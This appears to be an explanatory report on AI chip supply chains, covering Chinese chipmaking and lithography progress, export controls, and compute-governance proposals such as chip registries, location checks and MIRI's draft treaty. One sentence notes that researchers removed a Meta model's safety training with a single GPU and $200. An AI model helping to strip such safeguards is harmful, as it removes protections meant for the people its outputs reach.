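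SMIC has since made only a small advance on its 7 nm process. TechInsights examined a Huawei phone chip in December 2025 and found that SMIC had made it with a new process called N+3. N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's 7 nm process, but much less densely than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung have used since 2020. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools.

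Reliable figures for volume are harder to find, partly because SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm output. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for about 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year, about a third of TSMC's 3 nm output alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range.

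Huawei's planned output is small compared with the world's supply of AI chips. The 910C contains two dies and has about 80% of the computing speed of an H100. If Huawei put all 1.6 million dies into chips like this, it would have 800,000 chips, equivalent to about 640,000 H100s. If world sales grew 2.5-fold from 2025, they would reach about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei would supply about 2% of them.

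Counting all of Huawei's chips would also overstate what SMIC can make, because TSMC made some of the dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei's intermediaries, enough for a million 910Cs. TSMC learned of the link to Huawei in 2024 and stopped supplying the intermediaries.

The number of DUV machines in China probably doesn't explain why Huawei makes so few chips. Each Ascend 910 die is about 665 mm², so a wafer holds about 80 of them, of which 32 would work at a 40% yield. Huawei would need 50,000 wafers a year to make 1.6 million working dies. Two DUV machines could do all the immersion printing, assuming each wafer takes 50 immersion passes and each machine averages half its rated 295 wafers an hour. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, Huawei would need only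 20 of China's 340 machines.

### The HBM shortage in China

Memory is a more likely limit. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, which Chinese companies have not been able to buy legally since the American rules of December 2024 took effect. If Huawei had all the roughly 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers just before then, it could make about 875,000 910Cs. It planned to make about 900,000 in 2025 and 2026 together, so the stock would run out around the end of 2026.

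After that, Huawei will depend mostly on Chinese memory. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 of these chips. Huawei has announced its own HBM for its newer Ascend 950 series, without saying how much it can make.

CXMT began mass-producing ordinary fifth-generation DRAM without EUV in September 2026, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng"*. This is probably the industry's 1b generation, which SK hynix uses for HBM4 and makes with four EUV layers. If so, CXMT would have dense enough memory dies but would still have to stack them at a good yield.

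### China's own DUV machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026 at Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, according to a source cited in Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The company was founded in 2023 and has absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). The technology site The Information, which first reported the production, described plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 and deliver them to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Neither Aishengna nor these customers have confirmed any of this.

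China's five machines a year are few compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). By the end of 2027, Aishengna would have made 25 machines, equal to about 7% of the DUV machines already in Chinese fabs.

Potkin's source says Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts say making a few machines is very different from making ones that print thousands of wafers accurately and without breaking down. A chipmaker usually takes about a year to evaluate a new lithography machine and at least another year to approve it for particular layers, according to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc*. So a machine delivered in late 2026 probably won't be used much in commercial production before the end of 2028.

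China has announced such breakthroughs before. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, says China claimed to have a DUV machine of this general type years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. SMEE does sell simpler DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers now have a much stronger reason to accept a poor machine, since they may soon be unable to buy a good one.

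### China's EUV prototype

In early 2025, Chinese scientists finished a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. It nearly fills a factory floor and produces EUV light. By December 2025 it had not made a working chip, and later reports don't mention one.

Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the prototype by copying ASML's designs. China took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take machines apart and reassemble them, while a camera films each desk. Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

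The optics are the main weakness, as ASML's own history would suggest. China has found nothing equal to ZEISS's mirrors. An institute in Changchun connected the light source to an optical system, but Reuters' sources say the optics still need a lot of work. Second-hand parts are also a poor basis for mass production, because the supply of old machines to take apart is limited.

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a different EUV light source in Shanghai. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous running, and hopes to commercialize it within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company didn't switch the source on at the exhibition, and that it probably measured the power at the tin plasma, before the losses at the collector. ASML's current sources deliver about 500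 watts after those losses.

The company's timetable is possible for a light source. Cymer's sources delivered about 11 watts in 2012, and ASML reached 250 watts five years later. But Cymer had already worked on the problem for years and had ASML's money, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

Forecasts for Chinese lithography range from 2028 to after 2036, partly because they refer to different achievements:

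| Achievement | Date | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines in mass production | 2028 to 2031 | The bank UBS, via Soha |
| Immersion DUV machines at commercial scale | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 | Chinese government's target, via Reuters |
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 | People close to the project, via Reuters |
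| A commercially useful EUV machine | After about 2036 | UBS, and experts cited by Jo |

The AI Futures Project made its forecast in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. The forecast could still prove right, because five untested machines are not commercial scale. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, nevertheless presents the news as undermining the forecast.

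China could make its first EUV chips by either of the two dates and still not have a useful machine until much later. ASML took nine years to get from its first pre-production EUV machine to the first commercial chips. If China made its first working chips in 2030 and then needed half as long, it would reach volume production in 2034 or 2035. China could be faster than ASML because it knows that the technology works and has hired people who built it. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that success was "just a question of timeline". However, ASML had ZEISS and thousands of other suppliers, many of which China has to replace at the same time.

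### Rare earths and China's other counter-measures

China can restrict materials in return. Akimitsu's concentration index is 8,100 for rare-earth processing and 8,649 for graphite, scores that imply one country has a share of about 90% and 93%, respectively. Rare earths go into the strongest permanent magnets, and lithography machines use powerful magnets to move their wafers and masks.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, in response to American tariffs. Within weeks, some car factories in Europe, Japan and the United States stopped production because they ran out of magnets. In October China claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and said it would review uses in advanced chips individually. The method closely resembled the American rules on foreign machines.

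The threat worked, at least for a while. In November 2025 China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies, giving up an export control it valued in order to keep materials flowing.

China also objects to the MATCH Act. Under decrees it issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it breaks a contract to comply with another country's sanctions, according to IO+. If the Act passes, ASML could face punishment in China for refusing to service a machine and in the United States for servicing it.

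China's advantage in materials may not last as long as ASML's in lithography. Akimitsu points out that gallium isn't geologically rare. It is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and China dominates because it built the refineries. Other countries can build them too, though their plants may need subsidies to compete with Chinese prices. Each time China cuts off supplies, it gives those countries a stronger reason to build their own refineries, just as export controls give China a reason to build lithography machines.

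### Whether the controls bought time or sped up China's replacements

Supporters of the controls can point to the limited quality and volume of Chinese chips. Without the controls, SMIC could have bought EUV machines from 2019 onwards, like TSMC. Reuters' sources, who knew about the Chinese EUV programme and had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

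Opponents argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese toolmakers. Local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein figures published in Hindustan Times. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed this up. A chipmaker that could buy freely from ASML would have little reason to risk its wafers on Aishengna's machines.

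The effect of the controls is difficult to separate from China's existing plans. The Chinese government set up a large fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its EUV programme dates from about 2019, when the Dutch refused the EUV licence and the United States restricted trade with Huawei. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that China would eventually push ASML out of the market with or without the controls. China probably would have tried, but its chipmakers would have had less reason to help, and a new toolmaker needs their help because it learns what is wrong with its machines on customers' production lines.

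The controls have so far done limited damage to ASML's sales. China's share of its equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, as Chinese companies stocked up. In 2025 China provided 29.1% of ASML's total sales, and the company expects about 20% for 2026. But total sales are growing from €32.7 billion to about €44.5 billion, so sales to China would drop only from about €9.5 billion to €8.9 billion.

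A complete ban on sales and servicing would cost ASML more. Dassen has said a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15%, according to IO+. Other estimates put its service revenue in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so his figure must also include lost sales of machines that customers wouldn't buy without servicing. ASML could offset some of the loss by selling DUV machines meant for China to customers elsewhere, if they are short of them. It has warned it won't fully meet demand for its machines in 2027 and 2028.

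Further limits on new DUV machines would do little to reduce China's output of AI chips in the next few years, because its fabs already have far more machines than Huawei's chips need. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. The limits would affect ordinary chips more. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Manufacturers outside China are counting on new Chinese memory to bring down prices.

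A servicing ban would affect the machines SMIC already has. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but doesn't explain how that figure was reached. SMIC could slow the decline by taking parts from other machines, and it might also get outside help. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, expects that the machines would pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. A ban could therefore reduce China's chip output for a few years but lead to better Chinese-made machines afterwards.

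Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends partly on when AI becomes most important to military and economic power. If that happens before the mid-2030s, a few years of scarce chips could matter more than the later loss of ASML's Chinese market. If it happens afterwards, China may by then have its own supply chain, which the United States and its allies could no longer restrict.

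## What a concentrated supply chain lets governments monitor and restrict

Export controls use the chip supply chain to hold back one country. Governments could also use it to monitor or limit AI development everywhere, including at home. Researchers call this compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for it. The 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, disagreed about which of the measures they described would be desirable.

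### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI developers need computing power, data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing power more easily than the other two because they can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it.

Outsiders can detect a large concentration of computing power. A cluster of 20,000 H100 GPUs draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it needs a large building, permits and a big power connection. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the computers inside are running AI.

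Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy one after it is published. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody has a comparable measure of researchers' talent.

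A concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties. Inspectors can count chips at a few factories instead of searching for them around the world, and a buyer refused by TSMC has few alternatives. The chips also come in a few models with known specifications. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of chips at 7 nm and below in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Governments could therefore monitor them without monitoring phones and laptops.

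### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Visibility means knowing who has large amounts of computing power and roughly how they use it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large clusters and any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough computing power for such a run would cost at least $100 million. Calculating from their own inputs gives about $520 million, because the $100 million figure matches the training of GPT-4, which used a fifth as many operations. Both sums are far beyond a university's budget.

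Allocation means changing who gets computing power. A government can subsidize chips for medical research, deny them to a rival or slow AI development as a whole. The simplest way to slow it would be a quota on yearly chip production. But a quota would raise prices, hurt small buyers most and discourage investment in fabs, so production couldn't recover quickly if governments later lifted the quota.

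A "compute reserve" would avoid some of these problems. Governments would buy most of the best chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at whatever pace they considered safe. Chipmakers would keep their customers and their reasons to build fabs. But the cost would be enormous. Half of Nvidia's sales in its last financial year came to more than $100 billion, and stored chips lose value as better ones appear.

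Enforcement means making developers follow the rules. A regulator could tell cloud companies to cut off a customer that breaks them. Sastry and colleagues also describe ways to build enforcement into the chips:

- Chips could communicate at full speed only within a small approved group, so nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster.
- A chip could slow down or stop when its digital licence expires.
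- A large training run could start only after several parties approve it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

They call such methods "highly speculative". A remote off switch would also be an attractive target for hackers.

### Where along the chain a government could act

The times in the table come from production times and estimates in earlier sections. They show how long a complete cut-off would take to reduce the supply of working AI chips.

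| Point | What inspectors can count | Time to take effect | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Machines, spare parts and service visits | Years for new machines; perhaps 12 to 18 months for servicing | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Fab | Wafers, by process and customer | 4 to 6 months | Mainly Taiwan; China for SMIC |
| Memory maker | HBM stacks, by buyer | When the buyer's stocks run out, about two years for Huawei | South Korea, United States |
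| Packaging plant | Finished accelerators | About 2 months | Mainly Taiwan |
| Chip seller | Sales, by model and buyer | Days or weeks | Mainly the United States |
| Data centre | Installed chips, power use and sometimes the type of work | Immediately | The operator and its government |

Governments need cooperation from fewer companies near the start of the chain. Akimitsu gives advanced lithography a concentration index of 10,000, which means a single firm, and cloud computing an index of 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal-sized firms. But acting on toolmakers is slow, and it is imprecise because the same machine can print phone chips or AI chips. Data-centre operators can act at once and know much more about how customers use the chips, although there are many of them in many countries.

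Packaging plants are probably the best place to count new AI chips. By that stage an accelerator is easy to recognize from its HBM, and hardly any other product uses CoWoS. Counting will get harder as Amkor, Intel and others package more AI chips elsewhere.

A government that controls a central supplier can use it to gather information, even if it never cuts anyone off. Akimitsu recounts that Farrell and Newman, who described the chokepoint effect, called this the "panopticon effect".

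### A worked example: China's yearly output

The China AI Power Report Act, a bill in Congress, would require the American government to assess China's AI chips, fabs and chipmaking tools every year for three years, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

Counting chipmaking machines gives only a very loose upper limit on how many AI chips a country can make. If China's estimated 340 DUV machines each ran at half of 295 wafers an hour and each wafer needed 50 passes, they could print 8.8 million wafers a year. That would be enough for about 140 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, or 175 times as many as Huawei reportedly planned for 2026. Most of these machines make other chips. A count of EUV machines is more informative because they print only advanced chips, but estimates of the number needed per gigawatt still range from 1.2 to 5.7.

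Wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production, give a better estimate. The table uses SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's capacity and the reported yield for Huawei's chips. AI's share of the wafers and all the error margins are illustrative guesses.

| Input | Value | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year at 7 nm and below | 540,000 | A factor of 1.3 |
| Share used for AI chips | 25% | A factor of 2 |
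| Dies per wafer | 80 | Small |
| Share of dies that work | 40% | A factor of 1.3 |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | None |

540,000 × 0.25 × 80 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 2.16 million accelerators.

If every error pushed in the same direction, the true number could be anywhere from 640,000 to 7.3 million. Independent errors partly cancel, which narrows the likely range to 1 million to 4.7 million. Huawei's reported plan, equivalent to about 800,000 accelerators, is below that range. The plan would use only 9% of SMIC's capacity, so the guess of 25% may be much too high.

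Once Huawei has used up its imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), CXMT's forecast HBM output would limit Huawei to about 250,000 accelerators, so an analyst who counted only wafers could overestimate Huawei's output almost ninefold. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* also notes that the number of chips alone doesn't show which part is in short supply.

Access to the fab would help inspectors far more than better satellite photographs. If they knew the number of wafers to within 5%, and the yield and AI's share each to within 10%, the combined error would be about 15%.

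### Chip registries and location checks

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry to which manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. Each chip would need a hard-to-fake identifier, perhaps based on tiny random differences between chips. Inspectors could look for unreported chips by comparing a fab's reports with its purchases of materials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras, stock audits and interviews with fab employees. Governments have not yet set up such a registry.

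The United States has moved closer to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version gave companies six months to add location verification to export-controlled chips and required exporters to report diversion or tampering, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The version Eastland describes would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which may let companies rely partly on audits.

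Nvidia has started its own checks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software runs on the customer's servers and sends details of the GPUs to a service that Nvidia manages. It is neither a GPS tracker nor a remote off switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

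Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, equal to about six weeks of Rubin shipments at the latest reported rate. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also plans physical inspections but hasn't said how it would punish a customer that refuses. Software can confirm that an honest customer still has its chips, but a smuggler wouldn't install it, so the useful evidence is missing reports, which someone has to investigate.

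Several related measures were at different stages in early December 2026:

| Measure | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Track exported AI chips | Congressional leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill; not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote use | Same |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Limit Chinese companies' use of large clusters abroad | Issued in November 2026 |
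| Remote Access Security Act | Give the department authority over remote access | Proposed |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |
| China AI Power Report Act | Assess China's chips, fabs and tools yearly | A House committee approved it in January 2026; also introduced in the Senate |
| Fleet Intelligence | Check the location of GPUs | Nvidia's own requirement, not a law |
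| International chip registry | Record every transfer of an AI chip | Research proposal |

The remote-access measures are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department rule restricts shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have used data centres to train models.

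### MIRI's draft agreement

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that fears superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need inspectors' approval.

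Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the HBM and logic fabs through packaging and assembly to the data centre. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking tools would need approval from both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat tools more strictly because a country could leave the agreement and keep using its fabs for many years. The two countries could also cap the world's yearly chip production.

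Governments have agreed to factory inspections before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile plants for up to 13 years, and could weigh and sometimes x-ray the trucks that left. Chips are harder to check because their function isn't visible from the outside.

Taiwan would need special treatment, since most countries don't recognize it as a state and China claims it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC.

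The concentrated supply chain makes it much easier for governments to track new chips, but not to see what people do with them. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that a determined government couldn't easily defeat. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure the chips were switched off.

No government has adopted the draft, and its authors say there isn't yet the political will to do so.

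### Chips already in use

Controlling factories doesn't affect the chips people already own, which totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would have to find these chips too, because the danger depends on the number that remain hidden rather than their share of the total.

Finding these clusters would be difficult. The table combines the draft's estimates of that difficulty with the time the clusters would need to reach the banned level. It assumes they run at half their maximum speed.

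| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Small enough to remain undeclared | 2 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably findable | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours |

A hidden cluster could therefore break the ban long before anyone found it. But a low limit leaves some margin for late detection. In a year, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than GPT-4's training took in 2022. A secret project would need a much larger cluster to match today's best models, unless its algorithms were much better.

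### Better algorithms and specialized models

If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that needs 16 H100s today would need about five next year and fewer than one after three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, which would interfere with much of the work at Nvidia, TSMC and AI companies.

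Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing power, so regulators can keep watching the few companies that train them. This monitoring works for dangers that appear first in those models. It can't permanently stop others from developing a particular dangerous ability, but it may give governments time to prepare defences before the ability becomes cheap to develop.

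Some dangerous models may never need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with a single GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments need other policies for such cases.

### New suppliers and reluctant allies

Sastry and colleagues warn that countries cut off from chips could build a separate supply chain beyond the reach of present controls, as China is trying to do. An agreement like MIRI's would reduce this problem because China would be a member and inspectors could enter its fabs too. The inspectors would need the number of fabs to stay small, but one country wouldn't need to control them all. But China would have to accept inspections while the United States was still restricting its access to chips and tools.

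Allies may also refuse to cooperate, as the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists one option, a shared export list with licences from an international authority, but notes that such an arrangement is hard to maintain if a member decides to break it. A registry requires less agreement than an export ban because members can report their sales and still make them.

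### Who would control the controllers

Compute governance gives power to whoever runs it. Regulators could leak trade secrets, spy on citizens, favour established companies or block competitors. Sastry and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Leave consumer hardware and other small-scale computing alone.
- Collect as little private information as possible.
- Restrict computing in advance only when the possible harm is too great to deal with afterwards.
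- Review the rules at least once a year.
- Write legal protections against abuse into them.

Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. That argument is strong only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and remain under someone's control. Their draft agreement would also concentrate power, since at first only the United States and China would sit on its governing council, and each could veto decisions affecting every other country's computing.

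### Whether a shortage makes governance easier

New chips are easier to count during a shortage because few sit in warehouses and suppliers already have commercial reasons to track them. TSMC, for example, checks on its customers' data centres. Regulators could build on the records from this tracking.

A GPU shortage also makes export limits less costly for the seller. If Nvidia has other buyers for every GPU, it loses little revenue by refusing a suspicious customer. This may help explain why it recently accepted more controls, though it was also under heavy pressure from Congress.

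However, scarcity has made some export decisions harder. To get a licence to sell H200s to China, an exporter must show that the sales won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI. That is difficult to show while HBM is scarce, because each new H200 uses memory that could have gone into another chip.

High prices also make smuggling more profitable. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected. These rewards might have to be large because people inside a smuggling network also earn more when chips are scarce.

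A long shortage encourages customers to pay for new fabs and packaging plants, whether or not governments restrict exports. A production quota would encourage countries outside it to do the same. New plants would ease the shortage, but inspectors would have more sites to visit, and some might be in countries that refuse inspections. A registry would therefore be easier to set up now, while most AI chips still pass through a few plants in Taiwan, than after the new plants open.
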